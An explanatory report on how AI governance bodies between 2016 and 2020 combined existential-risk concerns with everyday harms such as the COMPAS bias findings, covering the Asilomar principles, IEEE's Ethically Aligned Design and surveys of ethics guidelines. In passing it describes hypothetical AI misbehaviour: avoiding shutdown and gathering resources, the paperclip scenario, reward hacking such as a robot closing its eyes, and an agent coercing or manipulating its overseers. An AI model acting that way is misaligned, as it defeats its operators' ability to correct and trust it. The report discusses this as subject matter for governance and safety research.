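# How AI governance groups of 2016–2020 combined catastrophic and everyday harms

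## What were the two kinds of worry about AI in 2016?

AI governance means deciding how people should build, use and restrain artificial intelligence, through laws, company rules, professional standards or research funding. In 2016 the people who worked on it had two different worries. One was that AI far more capable than any system of the time might escape human control, with consequences as severe as human extinction. The other was that software already used in courts, offices and police departments was harming people. Over the next four years, many nonprofits, industry bodies and expert groups put both worries on a single agenda.

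An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic harm is a broader term for harm on a very large scale, including existential risk. Everyday harms come from AI systems already in use, and include discrimination, loss of privacy and lost or worsened jobs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI as capable as people across most tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Writers in the late 2010s mostly called everyday harms "near-term" and the risks of far more capable AI "long-term". These labels were handy, but people came to argue about them too. They were also ambiguous, because they mixed up when a harm happens, how bad it is and what sort of system causes it.

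### Losing control

The fear is about as old as the field. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to I. J. Good, an early AI researcher who warned in 1965 that self-improving machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Baum thinks the book's sober tone helped people take the subject seriously. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also issued warnings, and by December 2014 the media were "buzzing" with talk of an existential threat, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

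The argument starts from an ordinary problem, which is that the goal designers give a system seldom captures everything they want. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, borrow an example from the standard AI textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, for ever. The argument then adds that some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off or repurposed, since then the task would go undone. It needs no malice towards people to act this way, and if it were more capable than the people in charge of it, they might be unable to correct the mistake in its goal. In the stock illustration,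 which appears in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips.

Russell and his co-authors did not claim to know how likely any of this was. They compared research on the problem to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Many AI researchers were not persuaded. Andrew Ng, whom Baum quotes, compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought the future was too uncertain for anyone to do useful work on it now. People therefore disagreed about both the odds and whether early research could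 help.

In January 2015 a good part of the AI profession nevertheless signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme, large-scale risks. The letter came out of a conference the institute had just held in Puerto Rico. Over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the total later passed 8,000. The signers included Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, as well as Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who disliked doom-laden headlines. They could all sign easily because the letter mentions neither extinction nor unemployment. Its signers called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and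 to avoid "potential pitfalls", and each could decide what those pitfalls were. Four days after the Centre's notice, according to Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced $10 million in grants for this research.

The details were in the attached agenda, a paper by Russell and colleagues. Its short-term half covers jobs and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and four engineering problems: verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security, and control. The long-term half covers the same four problems for much more capable systems, along with superintelligence, but doesn't return to economics or law. The agenda therefore includes both kinds of worry, but links them through engineering. Algorithmic discrimination, the everyday harm that would dominate 2016, has no heading, and race comes up only once, in a sentence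 on who might lose income to automation.

### A risk score in Broward County

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported the best-known case of that harm. It examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, none of them about race. Defendants answered the questions, or officials filled in the answers from criminal records.

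The journalists opened with two petty thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when the child's mother came running. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools from a Home Depot and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Borden's score was 8 out of 10 and Prater's was 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

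Two cases prove little, so ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Overall, the predictions were right 61 percent of the time, but the errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0 percent of black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had been labeled lower risk. After controlling for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender, the journalists found that black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to be predicted to commit a future crime.

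Northpointe rejected the analysis. In October a group of researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases, found the scores highly predictive, and pointed to a mathematical limit on how fair any score can be. An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows how such a limit works. In both groups, 60 percent of people with a high-risk label reoffend, as do 20 percent of those with a low-risk label, so each label indicates the same risk in either group. But 50 people in the first group get the high-risk label, and only 20 in the second. In the first group, 20 of the 60 people who never reoffend are wrongly labelled high-risk, or 33 percent. In the second, 8 of 72 are, or 11 percent. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, no score can have both equally reliable labels and equal error rates across the groups. Courts still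 have to decide which kind of fairness they owe a defendant, and the false alarm rates remain unequal.

Software far simpler than a superintelligence could already affect prison sentences. COMPAS calculated its scores from a questionnaire, using a formula that the company kept secret. A Wisconsin judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores rejected a plea deal in which the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and sentenced him to two years in prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence in the first place without COMPAS.

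### "A distraction"

A month after ProPublica's report, The New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016) by Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft. The article opens with the warnings of Musk and Bostrom, which Crawford said had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and used ProPublica's findings as one of her main examples of those problems. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom an AI "apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat left, while people who already faced bias were facing threats from AI now.

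Crawford made two claims there, and they need different evidence. The claim about whose fears get a hearing could be true even if no research funding shifted. The distraction claim, that attention or money given to existential risk is taken from everyday harms, describes a trade-off that an opinion article could assert but hardly measure. Crawford repeated the distraction claim in *Nature* that October with the law professor Ryan Calo. Crawford and Calo (2016), *There is a blind spot in AI research*, applies it to researchers, saying that fears about the future distract them from the risks of deployed systems.

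The US government was meanwhile seeking opinions on AI. Between May and July 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops with universities and professional bodies, and more than 2,000 people came. Conn (2016) covered the first two for the Future of Life Institute in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, and reported that many speakers wanted to put short-term concerns before AGI. Etzioni opened by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI later and that jobs and privacy needed work now. Crawford spoke about accountability, and White House staff about biased data in policing. The institute had reason to prefer a different emphasis, which makes Conn's account easier to trust, but these two workshops were about law and social good, which may have favoured short-term concerns. The Pittsburgh workshop in late June was about safety and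 control, and the programme for its companion technical session, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions*, lists speakers from the Future of Life Institute and Google Brain. The last workshop, in New York, returned to concerns of the next five to ten years, including inequality and labour.

In October the National Science and Technology Council published the government's conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council expected general AI to be at least decades away, and thought that worry about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It still recommended research on longer-term capabilities and told officials to watch for signs that general AI was getting closer.

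Some groups took a third position, that neither worry about superintelligence nor concern for people like Borden should slow AI down much. The workshops' organisers also received 161 written comments, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints a selection that bore on safety. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the control problem. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs", and worried mainly that alarm would get in the way of a beneficial technology. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed rogue AI as a misunderstanding but wanted scrutiny of people who misuse the technology.

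### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

The sharpest exchange of the year was about a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a one-question survey for Etzioni, asking its 193 fellows when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Of the 80 who replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none said within 10 years, 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent said more than 25, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts believed AI to be a threat to humanity.

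Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that Etzioni had asked about timing but drawn a conclusion about danger. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" and was plainly worried. They wrote that the same logic would allow one to ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They preferred a survey that Bostrom had used, in which more than half of the highly cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

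Dafoe and Russell were right that predicting a date does not show how much risk a person sees, though the quarter of respondents who answered "never" had in effect given a view on risk. Dafoe and Russell's own figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with them that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

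Another survey, reported by the blog Slate Star Codex, asked researchers the better question of whether Russell's version of the argument was any good. Most took a position between Crawford's impatience and Bostrom's alarm, with 65 percent calling the problem moderately important or important. Thirty percent thought the argument pointed to no real problem or to an unimportant one, and 5 percent put the problem among the most important in the field.

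### People with both worries, and bundling

People commonly came to speak of two camps, AI ethics and AI safety. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community focus mainly on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. Those in the AI safety community focus mainly on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and aligned with human aims. Baum called the factions "presentists" and "futurists" and wanted to reconcile them, but he conceded that the division was a generalisation and that some experts supported both causes.

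There is evidence for his view. Russell and colleagues had thanked Calo, who co-wrote the *Nature* article on distraction, for his feedback on the 2015 agenda. The agenda also quotes a 1990s paper in which Etzioni and Daniel Weld warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". The AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, but in the same submission it asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that government consider limits where machines decide too fast for people to oversee them. None of these fits easily into one camp, and people disagreed mostly about the order of priorities.

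That overlap is what made bundling possible. Bundling means placing catastrophic and everyday harms in one document, one organisation's remit or one argument, and by the end of 2016 there was an example of each:

- One document: the agenda of Russell and colleagues, with privacy and unemployment in its first half and superintelligence in its second.
- One organisation: Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a standing programme that took in professional ethics as well as the loss of control over AI.
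- One argument: the National Science and Technology Council's claim that tackling present security, privacy and safety risks is the best way to build capacity for the speculative ones.

Signing a shared document is the least demanding way to combine the two worries, because the signers can have different pitfalls in mind, as Musk and Etzioni presumably did when they signed the same letter. Arguing that the worries are connected is harder, because it requires explaining what links a biased risk score to a machine that nobody can switch off, and the explanation may be wrong.

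## How did principles and codes put both kinds of harm in one document?

Two years after its loosely worded open letter, the Future of Life Institute invited leading figures from universities and companies to a conference at Asilomar, in California, and asked them to agree on specific principles. The resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 short statements that cover privacy and the courts as well as superintelligence and existential risk. The institute counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among the signers.

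### Twenty-three principles under three headings

Five of the principles come under "Research Issues", thirteen under "Ethics and Values" and five under "Longer-term Issues". Most of the principles about everyday harms are in the middle group. People should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate (principle 12), and the use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail their liberty (13). Everyone should share in the prosperity that AI creates (15). If an autonomous system plays any part in a judicial decision, it should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit (8).

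Principle 8 reads almost as if it were written about COMPAS, the risk-scoring program whose maker kept the formula secret, but it calls only for an explanation. A company could disclose its formula, pass the audit and still sell a program with the racially unequal errors that ProPublica found in COMPAS. None of the 23 principles mentions bias, discrimination or race, although ProPublica had published its findings eight months earlier. Unemployment comes up only indirectly, in a research question about how to grow prosperity through automation "while maintaining people's resources and purpose".

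The last five principles concern far more capable AI:

- Principle 19, "Capability Caution", tells people to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus on them.
- Principle 20 treats advanced AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" and asks for care and resources to match.
- Principle 21 is the only one that names catastrophic or existential risks. It requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".
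- Principle 22 demands strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves.
- Principle 23 reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, and follows a norm from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* almost word for word.

Some of the principles under the three headings cover both everyday and catastrophic harms. Under Principle 5, development teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, which applies to carmakers rushing out a driverless car as much as to laboratories racing towards superintelligence. Principle 10, on "value alignment", is in the middle group but concerns the control problem that Russell and Bostrom had been describing. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) quotes two signers who interpreted it differently. Anca Dragan of Berkeley had the classic worry that robots, though they won't revolt,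 will optimise whatever people tell them to. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted to extend the principle to systems that work closely with people and leave the final decision to a human, which would include software that gives a judge a risk score.

### Ninety percent support, one sentence at a time

To draft the Asilomar principles, the Future of Life Institute started with existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and reduced it to a set of principles by looking for overlaps. Before the conference, it surveyed the attendees and heavily revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added new ones and, in several cases, wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90 percent supported.

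A rule that requires 90% agreement gives a veto to any group that makes up more than a tenth of the room. If people who feared extinction and people who found the idea fanciful were both present in such numbers, only wording that both groups could accept would pass.

The threshold also applied to each principle separately. If 100 people voted, each of the 23 principles could pass with 10 votes against it. That allows 230 rejections in total, enough for every voter to have rejected two principles. Actual dissent may have been much lower, but 90 percent support for each principle does not mean that 90 percent of voters supported the whole list. As the institute describes it, the survey also did not include a ranking of the principles.

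Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list but told the institute that he objected to what principle 19 implied. He agreed with the sentence itself because he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind, but he thought it implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He called that "a distraction" from problems that were nearer and probably bigger. He worried much more about job loss, and the need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income, than about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He also worried more that a terrorist would program an AI system to kill Americans than that a system would do so on its own.

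Crawford had used the same word in The New York Times, but she was an outsider criticising other people's priorities, while Weld had signed the principle he was objecting to. His terrorist example also doesn't fit well under the document's headings, because it is a catastrophic harm that doesn't require superintelligence and might not be far off.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that people working on AI safety should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become maximally capable. If they were wrong, he reasoned, they would have lost little. Taken literally, this is the kind of strong assumption that principle 19 warns against, though Yampolskiy meant it as a basis for planning, not a forecast. He and Weld could both endorse the principle, but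 they would have given a research funder very different advice. It is unknown how many other signers had reservations like Weld's.

Principle 21 leaves room for the same disagreement. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose two signers count only the deaths of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017. The first puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 percent, so the expected impact is 750 million deaths, far more than any war has caused. The second puts it at one in a billion, so the expected impact is 7.5 deaths, and a proportionate response might cost about as much as fixing a dangerous road junction. Both can sign in good faith because the principle scales the response to the probability but doesn't specify the probability, which is what people disagreed about.

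Politicians later read the principles as covering both kinds of harm. A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, reprints them with the "longer-term" heading intact. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes them as a way to encourage AI tools that improve people's lives, instead of a path that puts profit first and that some fear could end in human extinction. The analysis presents profit as the common cause of both worries, which connects them more closely than the principles do.

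### A committee for each subject

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with more than 400,000 members, combined the subjects by having a separate committee write a chapter on each. More than a hundred people contributed to the resulting document, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which came out as a draft for public discussion a month before the Asilomar principles. Its eight chapters cover general principles, building values into machines, research methods, AGI and superintelligence, personal data, autonomous weapons, economics, and law. The AGI chapter takes up seven of the 80 pages, compared with twelve for personal data and nine for economics.

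Half of the AGI committee's six members came from organisations concerned with existential risk. Its co-chairs were Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, and Carrick Flynn worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The other members were Yampolskiy, Bart Selman of Cornell and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. The committee did not have to persuade nine-tenths of the people writing about privacy and jobs, and it could go into far more detail than the drafters at Asilomar.

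The committee's chapter starts from the claim that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. After restating the argument about resources and self-preservation, the committee argues that safety may be hard to add afterwards, and gives the programming language C as an example. To save memory, C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. This made programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, in which data spills past the space reserved for it, and attackers were still exploiting these decades later. The designers might have avoided the problem if they had considered security as well as efficiency.

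The committee recommended that developers aim for systems that are safe by design and "corrigible", meaning that they let their operators shut them down and modify them, or even help them do so. A system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, and is stopped only by an outside restriction, is not safe by design even if the restriction works, so the committee wanted confinement and tripwires only as a backup. Organisations should set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance which events, such as rapid self-improvement, would trigger a special review. Researchers should share safety work freely but weigh the risks before publishing other results. The chapter closes with the same norm of Bostrom's that became Asilomar's principle 23.

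The committee compared the possible effects of future AI to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and warned that nothing guaranteed a good outcome. The chapter's argument does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It describes the possible disaster more vaguely than the Asilomar list does, but is much more specific about how to prevent one.

The volume covers everyday harms separately. The committee on values discusses biases in data and algorithms that disadvantage members of certain groups, and the economics committee complains that people are neglecting the complexities of employment. The main link between the volume's parts is the word "aligned" in its title, which has two meanings. For the committee on values, an aligned system respects the norms of the particular community that uses it, while for the AGI committee it is one that does not pursue the wrong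 goal with great power.

Some people worked on both sides of this division. Bourgon also sat on the values committee, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk belonged to the committee on general principles, which dealt with human rights, responsibility and transparency. These memberships are evidence that the AI safety community cared about more than its own chapter.

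The second version, published in December 2017 after more than 200 pages of public comments, added five sections. IEEE's *Executive Summary* opens with privacy, discrimination, lost skills and economic effects. AGI comes much later, in a group of "Future Technology Concerns" with autonomous weapons, machines that simulate emotion, and mixed reality. The heading also changed from the safety of AGI to the safety of "Alleged" AGI, and the summary attributes the danger to "some theories". The adjective may mean little, since the same summary also calls the capacity of machines for autonomy "alleged". AGI's new position is a clearer sign that it had become marginal to the project.

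By the time of the second version, IEEE had eleven formal standards projects that drew on the initiative, including ones on transparency, algorithmic bias, and data about children and employees. None was about AGI, and the closest was on fail-safe design for autonomous systems. This may have been more for practical reasons than because AGI was judged less important. A standard has to describe something that engineers can build and check, which wasn't possible for AGI in 2017.

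At least one reader wanted the project to go further in that direction. Commenting on the second version in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, asked where to find the part on the ethics of classification and recommended Crawford's work on it. She also wanted an end to imagery of robots taking over, saying that fearmongering did not work.

Neither version committed IEEE to anything on AGI, privacy or jobs. According to a disclaimer, the recommendations are the opinions of committee members. For the final edition, planned for 2019, the organisers wanted members to vote on every recommendation and expected to arrange the text by theme instead of by committee. The committee arrangement had let six people write a chapter on superintelligence, but the 2019 edition has no AGI chapter.

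### How common were documents like these?

Governments, companies and nonprofits published dozens of sets of principles in these years, and several scholars surveyed them. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines. He searched Google and five academic databases for texts no more than five years old, and kept those meant to cover the whole field of AI ethics. He left out most national documents and company policies, except the best known. He marked which of 22 issues each text discussed. Privacy, accountability and fairness were the most common, each appearing in 17 texts, while the future of employment appeared in eight.

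Besides the Asilomar list and the first version and 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, his sample includes four texts linked to one or both worries. The OpenAI Charter (2018) sets out how OpenAI intends to make AGI benefit everyone. China's Ministry of Science and Technology backed the Beijing AI Principles (2019). The Montréal Declaration (2018) is a code of ethics from the Université de Montréal. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examines how criminals, states and others might abuse AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among the report's issuers.

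Hagendorff's coding shows how little these texts have in common:

| Text | Words | Issues marked, of 22 | Fairness | Future of employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | 646 | 12 | Yes | No |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 | 40,915 | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Charter | 441 | 4 | No | No |
| Beijing AI Principles | 766 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Montréal Declaration | 4,754 | 11 | Yes | No |
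| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | 34,017 | 8 | No | No |

The number of issues a document covers has little to do with its length. The Beijing principles touch on 13 in 766 words, while the report on malicious use covers eight in 34,000. A short document can include many issues if it gives each one a sentence. The coding is also generous in places. For example, the Asilomar list is marked as covering fairness, justice and non-discrimination, though it doesn't mention discrimination. The report on malicious use differs from the rest because organisations from both communities worked together on a single subject and did not try to list everyone's concerns.

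At least three documents in Hagendorff's sample discuss AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, although he states that none of the guidelines discusses "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". He calls this the most striking omission of all, and his table has no row for AGI or existential risk. Principle 21 of the Asilomar list names existential risks. Hagendorff disregarded isolated mentions, except in guidelines so short that they consist of nothing else, such as the Asilomar list. The 2016 version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which he cites, has seven pages on how AGI could go wrong. The 2016 White House report also discusses superintelligence, if only to play it down.

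Hagendorff's word "malevolent" might exclude the IEEE committee's concern, which was badly specified goals rather than malice, but it does not exclude the Asilomar list, which names existential risk outright. The OpenAI Charter, which is about AGI throughout, and the Beijing principles, which call for continuing research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence, also count against him. At least five of the 21 texts therefore take up the subject, far fewer than the 17 that discuss privacy but closer to the eight that discuss employment.

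The OpenAI Charter mentions AGI but has no mark for privacy, fairness or employment. None of the sample's three reports from AI Now, the research institute that Crawford co-founded, has a mark for safety. Not counting the Charter, at least four of the 21 texts, or about a fifth, put both kinds of harm in one document. The Montréal Declaration and others might also qualify on a close reading.

The final paper, Hagendorff (2020), *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, only partly corrects the mistake. It adds a fourth AI Now report, which brings the sample to 22 and the count for employment to nine. Hagendorff no longer calls the absence of AGI striking. He now thinks guidelines can justifiably leave AGI out because it is "purely speculative". He allows that they could discuss it when considering bans on certain kinds of research, since many people in AI take the danger seriously. But he still treats it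 as fact that the guidelines do not discuss AGI. If anything, the new wording is easier to refute, because one of the guidelines has a chapter with AGI in its title.

In both versions Hagendorff suggests that AGI may be missing because most authors were computer scientists rather than philosophers, and adds that real experts tend to find the idea of strong AI absurd. The IEEE committee also fits this explanation poorly, because Selman and Yampolskiy both taught computer science, and Bourgon and Mallah worked for organisations that had spent years trying to interest engineers in the problem.

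Jobin and colleagues reviewed a wider set of 84 documents, 88 percent of them published after 2016, and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, and by responsibility and "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm, in 60 each. Privacy appeared in 47. Existential risk is not among the eleven, but the method could hardly have identified it separately, because non-maleficence covers safety, security, precaution, prevention and bodily integrity. A warning about human extinction would fall in the same category as a call for secure databases. The category also includes "non-subversion", the title of Asilomar's principle 17.

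Job loss has no category of its own either. The closest is solidarity, which covers social security and social cohesion and appears in only six of the 84 documents. The categories suit Jobin and colleagues' question of whether a global agreement on ethical AI was emerging, but they are too broad to show which harms the writers had in mind. We therefore can't infer from them that 78 documents ignored workers or that all 84 ignored catastrophe.

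The third large survey, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, sorted 36 prominent documents into eight themes, including privacy, accountability, fairness, and safety and security. Existential risk would again fall under safety. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out that all these surveys focused mainly on convergence. Scholars looking for what most documents share will pay less attention to something that a fifth of them contain. The surveys are therefore good evidence that privacy and fairness were standard by 2019 and existential risk was not, but poor evidence of how many documents contained both kinds of harm.

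Even the documents that combined both kinds of harm were less independent of each other than their number suggests. Mallah, who co-chaired the IEEE committee on AGI, worked for the institute that organised the Asilomar conference. Rossi, who commented on Asilomar's principle of value alignment, co-chaired the IEEE committee on values and sat on the same institute's scientific advisory board. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer and vice-chair of the IEEE initiative, also signed the Asilomar list. It is plausible, though nobody has tested it, that superintelligence got into such documents mainly because a few well-connected people helped to write them, rather than because the profession as a whole had come to see it as part of AI ethics.

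## What were the arguments for treating them together?

The people who drafted these documents rarely explained why superintelligence and discrimination belonged in the same text. Five works published between 2016 and 2021 offered reasons, or at least tried to narrow the divide. Four of the five had an author at an institute that studied existential or global catastrophic risk. Much of the case for treating the two together therefore came from people concerned with catastrophic risk, who had more to gain from an alliance because AI researchers and officials were less inclined to listen to them. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it is a reason to ask what each one offers someone who mainly worries about discrimination.

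### The same faults in weak and strong systems

The technical argument came first, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and preferred to focus on faults that people could already study in experiments.

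"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices. For example, the robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects), or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out new methods (unsafe exploration). It might throw away somebody's phone because nobody has time to check each decision (oversight), or use harsh factory chemicals in an office (a change of surroundings, or "distributional shift").

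The fifth problem, reward hacking, shows best how the same fault can occur in both weak and strong systems. Suppose the designers can't directly measure whether the office is clean, so they reward the robot for seeing no mess. The robot can then earn the full reward by closing its eyes, which is quicker than cleaning every room. Much simpler software can fail in a similar way. If an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type and judges popularity by clicks, an ad that briefly gets extra clicks by chance can stay on top permanently. At the other extreme, an agent whose reward depends on a person's approval has an incentive to coerce that person. In all three cases, the system pursues a measurable substitute for what its designers wanted.

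Amodei and colleagues concluded that work on such faults would be useful for risks "both short- and long-term". By their own account, though, the consequences differ. Engineers can catch a broken advertising system in testing, or replace it after losing some revenue. An agent that acts over long periods and has found an easy reward has no incentive to stop, and may do serious damage before anyone corrects it. Trial and error may not work for the more powerful system, so the same fault may need a different remedy there.

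Most of the everyday harms in the paper also differ from the ones Crawford had complained about. Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness and privacy, but listed both as separate, related problems. The closest link is in their discussion of distributional shift. Speech recognisers trained on standard recordings did badly on accented speech, and were usually overconfident about their wrong transcriptions. The researchers presented this as a technical weakness, but it also means that people with those accents get worse service than others. An autonomous agent with the same weakness might overload a power grid because it wrongly detects an electricity shortage in a region. A method that made systems recognise their own uncertainty would help in both cases.

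COMPAS is harder to fit into this argument. Specifying the goal more carefully would not settle the dispute over its scores, because someone would still have to choose between two kinds of fairness, and that choice is more a question of justice than of engineering.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) went further by comparing three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. This resembles a standard research problem about how a system should behave when its supervisor isn't paying attention. But Uber's managers already had a way to check on operators and rarely used it. The National Transportation Safety Board faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016,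 the driver could have overridden the Autopilot software but had come to rely on it too much.

Better software might have prevented both crashes, but Raji and Dobbe argued that the companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so they should have expected the software to fail and made sure that the safeguards around it worked. They also objected to the idea that harm is usually an accident. A company can know that a product harms people and keep it because it is profitable, and a better objective function doesn't change that. Netflix, for example, faced a class action over the private viewing records that it exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations. Raji and Dobbe doubted that the company would have compromised without a law protecting those records.

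Raji and Dobbe use only a few cases, which they picked to illustrate their argument, but their objection to a purely technical link between catastrophic and everyday harms is strong. It is weaker as an objection to treating the harms together at all, because managers at a laboratory with a dangerously capable system could also ignore a monitoring tool. Inspections, incident reports and legal liability could apply to that laboratory as well as to the companies Raji and Dobbe describe. Their paper therefore gives a reason to link the two concerns through organisations and law, whereas Amodei and colleagues had linked them through algorithms.

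Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, give some idea of how far the technical overlap extends by comparing 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Both fields study distributional shift, but ethics researchers ask whether a model stays fair and safety researchers ask whether it stays accurate. Methods that give affected people a say in the design were almost entirely absent from the safety papers, and most work on reverse-engineering neural networks was absent from the ethics papers. None of the 59 papers they classed as properly connecting the fields dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field. The connecting papers more often dealt with values, for instance by using a safety technique to ask whose moral views a system should follow. A language model did much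 of the sorting and 59 is a small number, but the pattern suggests that work on engineering reliability has not brought the fields together in the way Amodei and colleagues' argument would lead one to expect.

### Should AI researchers care about society at all?

Baum's reconciliation relied more on a shared opponent than on shared faults. He proposed replacing the division between present and future with one between "intellectualists", who think people should develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who think they should develop it for its effects on society. People worried about biased sentencing and people worried about extinction would then be on the same side. To show how this would sound, he rewrote the opening of Crawford's article. Crawford had called the fear of superintelligence a "distraction", but Baum applied the word to "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of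 AI as a pure scientific achievement. He then listed inequality at work, at home and in the courts, though he left out Crawford's sentence on sexism and racism. Next he listed medical safety, self-driving cars and weapons, and he ended with an existential threat, of which he wrote that there may be "some chance".

He suggested three joint projects:

- Social norms: make it normal for AI researchers to try to benefit society, so that more of them are willing to work on any of its problems.
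- Technical research: pursue work that applies to AI of any period, for which his example was the paper by Amodei and colleagues.
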